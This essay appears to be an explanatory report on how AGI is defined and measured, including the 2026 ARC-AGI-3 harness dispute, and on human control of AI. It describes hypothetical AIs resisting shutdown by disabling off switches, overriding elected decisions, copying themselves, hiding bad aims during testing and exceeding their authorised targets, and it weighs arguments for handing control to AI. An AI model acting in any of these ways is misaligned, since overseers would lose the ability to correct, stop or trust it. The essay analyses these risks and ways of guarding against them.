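*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% in total counts as AGI.

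| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has smaller parts that are scored separately. For on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. The adaptation task is a card game in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

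Both models scored zero for storage, which means neither could retain new information from one day to the next. Developers partly get around this by giving a model very long documents each time it is used. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that make a system look more general than it is, and don't expect them to be enough for work that builds up over weeks.

A sum can hide a gap like this. A system with a perfect score for everything except memory storage would get 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead averages over many ways of combining the scores, from the ordinary mean to stricter methods in which a zero anywhere makes the total zero. GPT-5's total then falls to about 24%. The stricter methods may penalize gaps too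 heavily, since a person who can't form new memories can still reason, but the drop shows how much the total depends on letting a high score in mathematics offset a low one in memory.

The score is also less objective than an exam mark. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples and let people do the grading, so two graders could reach different totals. This approach makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, but it may also help explain why there are so few results. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on their published scores.

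### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the computer scientist François Chollet, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A chess program may need millions of games to become good, whereas a child can learn the rules in an afternoon.

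The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and for each level it recorded the median number of actions among those who finished. An AI that needs more actions than this median is learning less efficiently than people do.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and conclude that AGI was created at "about this time". The launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, but they gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize published that score on the same day, along with a second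 score of 62.7% for the same model.

The two runs used different harnesses, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

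There is a good case for the second harness, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and it seems odd to take that away from a model. OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the setup retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

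ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it makes comparisons fair and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

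The choice of harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best standard result. The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. A harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. So 99.9% is a fair score for Astra together with its adapter, but someone who uses the model with other software shouldn't expect the same.

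But the gap between the two scores doesn't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because ARC Prize wouldn't have called it one at 99.9% either. When the foundation launched the test, it said a top score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Still, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

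Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence, and that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria Marcus had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks. His criteria are demanding, though, and an earlier list included writing a 10,000-line program without a bug, which few well-educated adults could do.

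### One model, five verdicts

Applied to Astra, the five definitions give the following results.

| Definition | Evidence | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical cognitive tasks** (Legg) | Nobody has agreed on a list of tasks | Unsettled |
| **Economically valuable work** (OpenAI) | Mixed results on office work and no direct test | Not shown |
| **Performance and generality** (Morris and colleagues) | At least as good as the chatbots of 2023, but no full benchmark exists | At least Emerging AGI, with Competent AGI unproven |
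| **Human abilities** (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Not shown |
| **Learning new skills** (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game | ARC Prize does not claim so |

OpenAI's definition is hard to apply to its own model, Astra. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating workflows. We can't tell from these scores whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work, because that depends on how well people would do and how much of the economy the tasks represent. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but reported no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Next Web reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

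Astra's Hendrycks score would depend heavily on memory. If it still got zero for long-term storage, it couldn't score above 90%. A grader would also have to decide whether to give it any credit for its adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning through a game raised its ARC-AGI-3 score, but Hendrycks and colleagues might well call that another contortion, since it doesn't help the model remember the game a week later.

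On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, Astra is clearly an AGI, but then so was GPT-4.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the moment when AGI arrives. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a milestone because its explosion proved that it worked and it had an immediate effect on the war. They argue that AGI will have neither property. No particular level of ability will mark its arrival, and its economic effects will come slowly, because people have to build products, retrain staff, reorganise firms and change laws. Electricity and computers took decades to spread for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that businesses and governments will not need to do anything in particular if a company announces that it has built AGI.

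Narayanan and Kapoor use the same argument to explain why there are so many definitions of AGI. People care about AGI because of what they expect it to do to the world, but they have to define it by properties of the system. Those properties are only loosely connected to the system's effects, which depend on where and how people use it. A hospital could have an AGI ready to use and see no change for years while it sorted out its records and insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

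One reply is that a change can be real even if nobody can date it, as when a child becomes an adult. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads Brockman's claim this way and points out that the first smartphone began an era although it lacked many features of today's phones. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

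The reply is effective against the view that a vague term can't describe anything important. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that people will recognise AGI in hindsight, because people recognise eras of this kind in hindsight too. A regulator has to decide on precautions before a launch and can't wait for that later judgement.

The claim that effects will be slow is more doubtful. It fits jobs and economic growth, but some harms don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need ordinary businesses to reorganise around them first. An AI that speeds up AI research could also have large effects even if only one company used it.

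But such effects come from particular abilities, which a system could have without being an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can create a pandemic pathogen, one that can attack power grids and one that can do all of AI research by itself. Thresholds for these abilities would be easier to test than a threshold for AGI, and each would suggest a specific precaution. OpenAI already has a threshold for cyberattacks. It says Astra has crossed it, and it has restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, although people still disagree about whether the model is an AGI.

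### What the label implies about control

Calling a system an AGI implies nothing about control by itself. An argument from one to the other needs a second premise:

1. This system is an AGI.
2. People cannot control any system that is an AGI.
3. Therefore people cannot control this system.

None of the five definitions contains the second premise. OpenAI's comes closest because it requires autonomy, but a system can work without step-by-step direction and still stop when told to. Yampolskiy would defend a premise like this for machines far more intelligent than people, which doesn't cover a system that only matches a well-educated adult. The premise could still be true, for instance because an AGI can copy itself and work much faster than the people watching it, but these abilities aren't part of the definitions and would need separate evidence.

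A more capable model does not necessarily overstep its authority more often. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when they faced a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra 0% of the time. This was the company's own test of one kind of behaviour, so it is weak evidence that people control Astra in general. OpenAI has since abandoned Astra's planned release over safety concerns, Live Science reports.

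Suppose two hospitals buy the same AGI. One lets it print recommendations, keeps a log and regularly practises working without it. The other gives it the administrators' passwords and dismisses the staff who used to check its decisions. The system would get the same AGI score in both, so a regulator who knew only that score couldn't tell which hospital to inspect first.

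## What control means, and when an AGI is safe

A hospital that practises working without its AGI has more control over it than one that dismissed the staff who checked its work. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes four meanings of "control", using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
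| **Implicit** | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| **Aligned** | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| **Delegated** | Doesn't wait for an order, and drives to the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Further down the table, the car relies more on its own judgement and less on the passenger's words. Explicit control is dangerous when people give bad orders. The Baidu taxis that stopped in the middle lane in Wuhan show how an immediate stop can be dangerous. Aligned control fails when the car guesses wrong, for example if the passenger wanted to stop because they smelled smoke. Yampolskiy accepts that the AI is in charge under delegated control. He concludes that people must choose between an AI that carries out their unsafe orders and one that decides for them.

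The choice is less stark if the passenger can override the car. A car might head for the rest stop by default but pull over immediately when the passenger says "no, now". The passenger would have aligned control over ordinary requests and something closer to explicit control in an emergency. A car that kept driving because it was confident in its own plan would be out of the passenger's control, however well it guessed what the passenger wanted, and would not be a tool in Tegmark's sense.

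### Containment before alignment

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in January 2026 that containment has to come before alignment and that the industry was working on them in the wrong order. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that he defines containment as the ability to set boundaries on an AI, restrict its agency and enforce the restrictions. He thinks alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

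Containment is only part of control. An AGI on a sealed computer with no network connection is well contained, but if it ignores every request, nobody can direct it.

Suleyman's order makes practical sense because an engineer can check whether a computer has a network connection or whether a payment needs a second person's password, but nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights. Limits also help if the developers are wrong about those aims. However, a limit only works while the system can't get around it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that controlling AIs becomes infeasible once they are capable enough. If so, containment is temporary, and developers have to solve alignment before AIs reach that point.

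Suleyman wants to avoid building systems like that. He calls a self-improving AI that sets its own objectives "the anti-goal" and instead proposes "humanist superintelligence", which would exceed people in particular domains such as medicine. One of Microsoft's medical systems correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with roughly 20% for doctors who had to work without colleagues or reference books. But that system works by directing general-purpose language models through a diagnosis, so it illustrates restricting what a general AI does, which is what Suleyman means by containment, rather than doing without general AI.

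### Four AGIs running a power grid

An AGI can be controlled without being safe. Suppose a country uses an AGI to run its electricity grid, and consider four ways this could go:

1. Ministers direct the AGI and engineers can overrule it. It keeps the power on and the bills low.
2. The same AGI has the same working off switch, but a new president orders it to cut off districts that voted against him, and it does.
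3. Nobody can overrule the AGI, but its aims are good. When parliament votes to close a power station, the AGI keeps it open because it calculates that closing it would cause deaths in winter.
4. Nobody can overrule the AGI, and its aims are bad. It diverts electricity to data centres that run more copies of itself, and hospitals lose power.

People control the first two AGIs equally well, and testing their off switches would give the same results. Only the first is safe, because of who gives the orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also separates safety from human control, requiring powerful systems to be safe, aligned with human intent and subject to human control.

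A country could protect itself against the president by building an AGI that refuses certain orders, but then he would have less control over it, and so would a good president who gave one of those orders for a good reason. Dividing the control might work better. Several parties, such as a court and the grid's chief engineer, could each have the power to stop an action, and a dangerous action would need all of them to agree. This would make the AGI easy to stop and hard to misuse, but it would cause some delays and needless stops.

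The third and fourth AGIs may look identical for years. An AGI with bad aims has a reason to keep the power on until it no longer needs anyone's goodwill, so people can't tell from a good record which of the two they have. The third AGI might be harmless, but to call it safe, someone would have to show that its aims are good and will stay good, and no one could correct the AGI if that turned out to be wrong. People would also disagree about what counts as harm. The AGI's decision about the power station may be acceptable to someone who counts only deaths, but it won't be to someone who thinks overriding an elected parliament is itself a serious harm.

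Whether an override makes an AGI safer depends partly on how likely the people holding it are to misuse it. To take some invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the AGI's aims are bad, and that a working override would prevent the resulting harm nine times out of ten. The override then cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that the people holding the override would use the AGI to do serious harm, the total risk is about 1.5%, still lower than it would be without the override. But if the chance of misuse were 6%, the total would be about 6.5%, which is higher than the 5% risk with no override.

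### Handing decisions to AI

Some people think humanity should eventually accept something like the third AGI, and in late 2026 executives at the largest AI companies began to argue about this in public. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a distinction that helps clarify the argument. In a trust-handoff, AIs become able to do people great harm, and people rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, AIs make decisions for themselves in practice, even if not officially. Both are matters of degree, and a trust-handoff can happen without a decision-handoff. For example, an AI that guards a company's network may be able to take over the network and hide the evidence, even if the staff still approve everything it proposes.

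Conversely, people may be sure that an AI will obey them and never lie, and still reasonably not want it to make decisions. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests a further kind, an "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings. People have long had the same worry about tool AI that only gives advice.

There are three main arguments for handing decisions over to AI. The simplest compares AI to self-driving cars. As Mills (2026) describes it in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, people should drive much less, if at all, once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once an AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

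The analogy between driverless cars and an AI that governs a country is weaker than it seems. People agree on what a crash is, cars drive billions of miles, and a regulator can order a bad model off the road. Governments have no agreed measure of success, and each has only one country to learn from. A driverless car's passenger also still chooses the destination. In Yampolskiy's terms, a good driverless taxi is under implicit or aligned control, whereas an AI that governed a country would be under delegated control.

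The second argument is about morality. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, predicts that AIs will make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, and warns that people of the 21st century could lock in their moral beliefs. Many societies once accepted slavery, and people today may be making equally bad mistakes without noticing. If they used superintelligence to make their values permanent, those mistakes could last. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, told the organisation that handing high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral philosophy is the most likely route to a great future.

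This is the strongest of the three arguments, because it would apply even to people who were kind and well informed. But it conflates who is in control with whether values can change. Humans were in control when they abolished slavery. A constitution that kept decisions with humans and stopped any generation from fixing its values forever would avoid much of the danger. It is also unclear how people with poor moral judgement could pick out an AI with good moral judgement. Perhaps they could recognise a good argument they would never have thought of, as a student can follow a proof, but there is no agreed way to check moral arguments.

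Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AIs will become less and less competitive, so it argues that people should plan to defer as safely as they can. By deferring, it means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It would hand this work to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, since weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. Redwood claims only that a handover is better than the alternatives, so its argument fails if governments can change what is competitive.

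Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes a handover for nearly the same reason that Redwood Research plans for one. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture giving his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's, he imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Its owners, like those of Gwern's trading firms, would have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened across the economy, people could lose control of commerce without choosing to. According to Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he thinks humanity is justified in staying in charge because it built civilisation. The review agrees, but objects that his remedies would leave a few companies in control of AI.

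Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best argument against handing authority to AI after the press had cast him as a supporter of the idea. On 25 November, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He pointed out that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

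This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AIs being bad at governing. But people who keep the right to decide will sometimes decide worse than an AI would, and some of them may die as a result. Amodei accepts that risk for government but not for everything. He said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn things over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources partly according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He now separates governing people from performing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. Even for tasks, he would set limits, especially on AIs building their own successors without meaningful human supervision.

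Tasks and political decisions can be hard to separate on a power grid. Keeping supply equal to demand is a task, but during a shortage the same software may also have to choose which district loses power, which is a political decision, and do both within a second. Parliament could set the order of priority in advance and let the AGI apply it, which would keep the decision with people for every shortage that parliament had foreseen.

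Amodei's rivals sound firmer than he does about human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one probably requires the whole industry to leave its default path (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said in early November that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Amodei called some of this talk commercial and political positioning, since the same companies keep releasing products that automate more work (CIOL, *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*). No executive in this dispute has publicly argued that AIs should govern people, so they seem to disagree less about keeping humans in control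 than about who sincerely wants it.

It is unclear whether any of them has a way to reach that goal. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that every plan he has seen for building superintelligence ends in a handover of control or something worse, and that the only real alternative is not to build it. He discusses a proposal from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to use AIs to monitor other AIs so that the aligned ones stay ahead of the misaligned ones. Barak thinks people will lose control on the current path. His plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

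OpenAI proposed its own cap on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They argued that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding (Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). They therefore disagree with anyone who would settle for the third AGI. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is at best a rough guide to how hard a system is to control, because training a model to act successfully can make it much more capable without making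 it better at predicting text. OpenAI would combine it with other tests and look especially at whether people can still monitor the model.

A handover might be less frightening if people could undo it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests several reasons why AIs might return decisions to humans. For example, they might conclude that the handover had been a mistake by human standards, or find that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of ability. The paper advises keeping human institutions running in the meantime, which is sensible, but in each of these cases the AIs decide whether to give control back. People could take it back only if the AIs accepted correction even when they disagreed with it.

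### Why a goal-maximiser would resist the off switch

AI researchers call this property corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require four things of a corrigible system:

- it tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down
- it doesn't manipulate or deceive them
- it repairs safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers
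- it preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems

A system that only maximises a score will tend to fail the first requirement. Suppose the grid AGI expects 100 points if it runs for the coming year and 0 if engineers shut it down at the start, and it estimates a 20% chance that they will. If it leaves the off switch alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 points. If the effort of disabling the switch lowers its score by 1 point, it can expect 99, so it disables the switch. The higher expected score is reason enough, even if the system doesn't fear death or dislike the engineers.

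Awarding points for being shut down doesn't solve the problem. If the award is 50, the AGI still prefers to disable the switch. If it is 150, the AGI will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the engineers. The award has to match exactly what the AGI would otherwise have expected. Armstrong had proposed a correction of this kind, which Soares and colleagues analyse:

score if shut down = points for shutting down properly + θ

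θ = expected points if nobody presses the switch − expected points for shutting down properly

The AGI's expected score is now 100 points whether or not anyone presses the switch. Disabling the switch would lower the score to 99, so the AGI does not disable it.

The correction also removes the AGI's reason to keep the switch working. If the wire breaks and mending it would lose the AGI 1 point, the AGI will leave it broken. It might also build a second AI to help run the grid and leave out the off switch to save effort. The correction therefore meets the first requirement but not the third or fourth, and Soares and colleagues conclude that no proposal they know of meets all four.

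Later work suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to their example. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that agents whose choices satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to get an off switch pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when that means giving up something else they value. One condition is that the agent can rank its options fairly completely, so he proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, while still preferring good results to bad ones when the running time is the same.

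Current language models don't maximise one simple score, so these proofs don't show that these models will resist shutdown. Developers can also train for obedience directly, and a spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. But any system pursuing a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying on, and training has to outweigh that incentive even in situations the developers didn't anticipate.

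Corrigibility also makes no difference to the second grid. An AGI that accepted every correction would accept the president's as well.

### A number and a reason to believe it

Keep The Future Human counts a system as under "meaningful" human control only if people are closely involved in what it does and keep the key decisions for themselves. Where the system does act on its own, it must come with guarantees that limit what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they estimate how long a part will run before it fails and publish the estimate with the evidence for it.

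A safety claim has to name the event, the period and the conditions before anyone can test it. Someone could at least test the claim that "this version of the software, on this grid, will cut off a hospital less than once in a million hours", but not the claim that "our AGI is 99.9% safe", which leaves out all three.

The simplest reason to believe it would be a long record without a failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

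P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, T has to be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would run for T hours without a failure only 5% of the time. So e^(−T/1,000,000) = 0.05, which gives T = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million hours. A single AGI would need 342 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 3,000 hours each, or 125 days. If one copy failed once during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the thousand copies.

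That makes the test look practical, but even one failure in a million hours adds up when there are many copies. A thousand copies run for 8.8 million hours a year, so they could pass the test and still fail almost nine times a year between them. This may be fine if a failure means a wrong bill, but not if it means a national blackout. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing would require a thousand copies to run without a failure for 342 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from calculations like these that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

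Even driverless cars run into this problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths per mile than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. An AI that governs would presumably need a better record than a car, and it would be much harder to find a unit like the mile for measuring that record.

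The unit of measurement can also obscure how often the AGI's obedience is tested. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours, engineers order the grid AGI to stop an action. Over three million hours, they give 3,000 such orders. If the AGI obeys all of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than one order in 1,000. That is much weaker evidence than "one in a million" suggests, and it comes from ordinary orders, not from an attempt to shut the AGI down for good.

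### When the hours stop counting

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the test resembles real use. If a developer updates the model after 125 days, the 3 million hours tested only the old version. The developer may have good reason to think the update changed nothing important, but the guarantee then depends on that reasoning as well as on the test. A botched update set off the defect in Knight Capital's router. An AGI that learns from experience changes even without an update.

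Running a thousand copies at once shortens the test, but no copy has run for more than 125 days, so the test can't reveal a fault that appears after six months of accumulated memories. The copies also share the same weights and may face the same heatwave on the same afternoon. A heatwave that causes one copy to fail may cause hundreds to fail, so the number of independent trials is much smaller than the number of hours.

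Testing provides weaker evidence of safety if the AGI can tell that it is being tested. Suppose that before testing there is a 50% chance that an AGI is safe, a 49% chance that it fails openly about once in 100,000 hours, and a 1% chance that it is dangerous but behaves perfectly during tests. After 3 million hours without a failure, the second possibility is practically ruled out, since such an AGI should have failed about 30 times. The other two possibilities would both produce a clean record, so the odds between them are still 50 to 1. The chance that the AGI is safe has risen to 98%, but the chance that it is dangerous and hiding it has nearly doubled, to 2%. Another 3 million hours without a failure would not change either figure.

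To lower the 2%, people need a different kind of evidence. They could examine the model's internal activity, or run tests that it can't distinguish from real use. Reading models' written reasoning has helped, but Brockman expects this to work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### Proof instead of testing

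A mathematical proof can cover cases that no test has reached. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme that aims for proofs about AI systems. It has three parts, which the power grid can illustrate:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. For the grid, it would cover how demand, weather and the loss of a line change the flow of electricity.
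- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example that no line ever carries more than its limit and no hospital loses power for over a minute.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows, or will fail with at most some stated probability.

The proof gives both a bound on the risk and a reason to believe it, but the bound holds only if the world model is right. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a blackout is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The real chance of a blackout could then be as high as 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it.

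In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) bases his objections on this gap. A proof is about symbols, and nobody has a model of the human body or of society detailed and accurate enough to prove much about how an AI will affect either. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an imperfect model, which can include its own uncertainty and allow for more possibilities than really exist, so that a proof covers the true one. That works for a grid, where physicists know the equations. But a model that included everything people might do would probably let the verifier approve almost nothing.

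The specification is also hard to get right. Aguirre gives "a human can shut the system down" as an example of a property to prove. A programmer could prove that the power goes off whenever the stop signal arrives, but the AGI might already have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the engineer not to send the signal. Someone has to think of each of these failures before it can go into the specification, as with the harms that Bengio's Predictor is meant to prevent.

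Critics also worry that modern models are too large to verify. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of neural networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions, but those networks had about 300 units each, and language models have billions of weights. The usual response is to leave the model unverified and prove properties of a small program around it, which Aguirre calls a wrapper. If the wrapper blocks every action that lacks a proof of safety, nobody needs to understand the model itself.

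It is feasible to prove that programs of a useful size meet their specifications. In 2009, Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI is now greatly reducing the work such proofs require. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for this, and on 27% of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Because a simple checker confirms each proof, people have to trust the specification, which the researchers supplied, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

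World models and specifications have advanced much less. ARIA, a British research funding agency, launched a £59 million programme in 2024 to build AI "gatekeepers" on these principles, with power grids among the intended uses. Bengio co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but nobody can yet calculate the bound he proposed on the Predictor's risk.

For now, the realistic guarantees are narrow. For example, a grid operator could use a wrapper proven never to let the AGI disconnect more than 2% of homes at once. This would limit the damage from bad aims even if nobody knew what those aims were. It would also limit what the president could make the AGI do, unless he could have the wrapper replaced.

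## Tool AI as any AI that people can control

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Karnofsky instead uses "tool" for AI that only gives advice. Nearly any product helps somebody with some goal, so whether an AI meets Tegmark's definition depends almost entirely on whether people can control it. AGI doesn't meet it for now because nobody knows how to control one. The grid AGI would meet it if engineers could prove enough limits on the system and show that they would always be able to stop it.

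### An approval rule like the one for drugs

Tegmark wants AI to be regulated like drugs. A regulator would sort AI products by how much harm they could cause, as drug regulators already do with cough medicine and fentanyl. In a podcast debate in late 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he put translation software near the bottom, since its worst failure would probably be an embarrassing phrase, and an advanced AI for DNA synthesis much higher. Before a high-risk product could be sold, its developer would have to measure its benefits and harms and convince independent experts with no money at stake that it was safe enough.

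The developer carries the burden of proof because regulators can't foresee every harm. Tegmark's example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born with missing limbs. A ban on drugs that cause missing limbs wouldn't stop the next drug from damaging babies' kidneys, so the regulator asks the maker to look for side effects of any kind. Similarly, he thinks a law could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as an AI teaching terrorists to make bioweapons, without defining superintelligence. Tegmark describes the victims as American, but the American regulator had refused to approve the drug and most of the victims were in other countries, which strengthens his example.

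He expects the rule to change what companies spend money on. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on safety and clinical trials. If they couldn't sell an AGI without showing that they controlled it, the first company to work out how would make a fortune.

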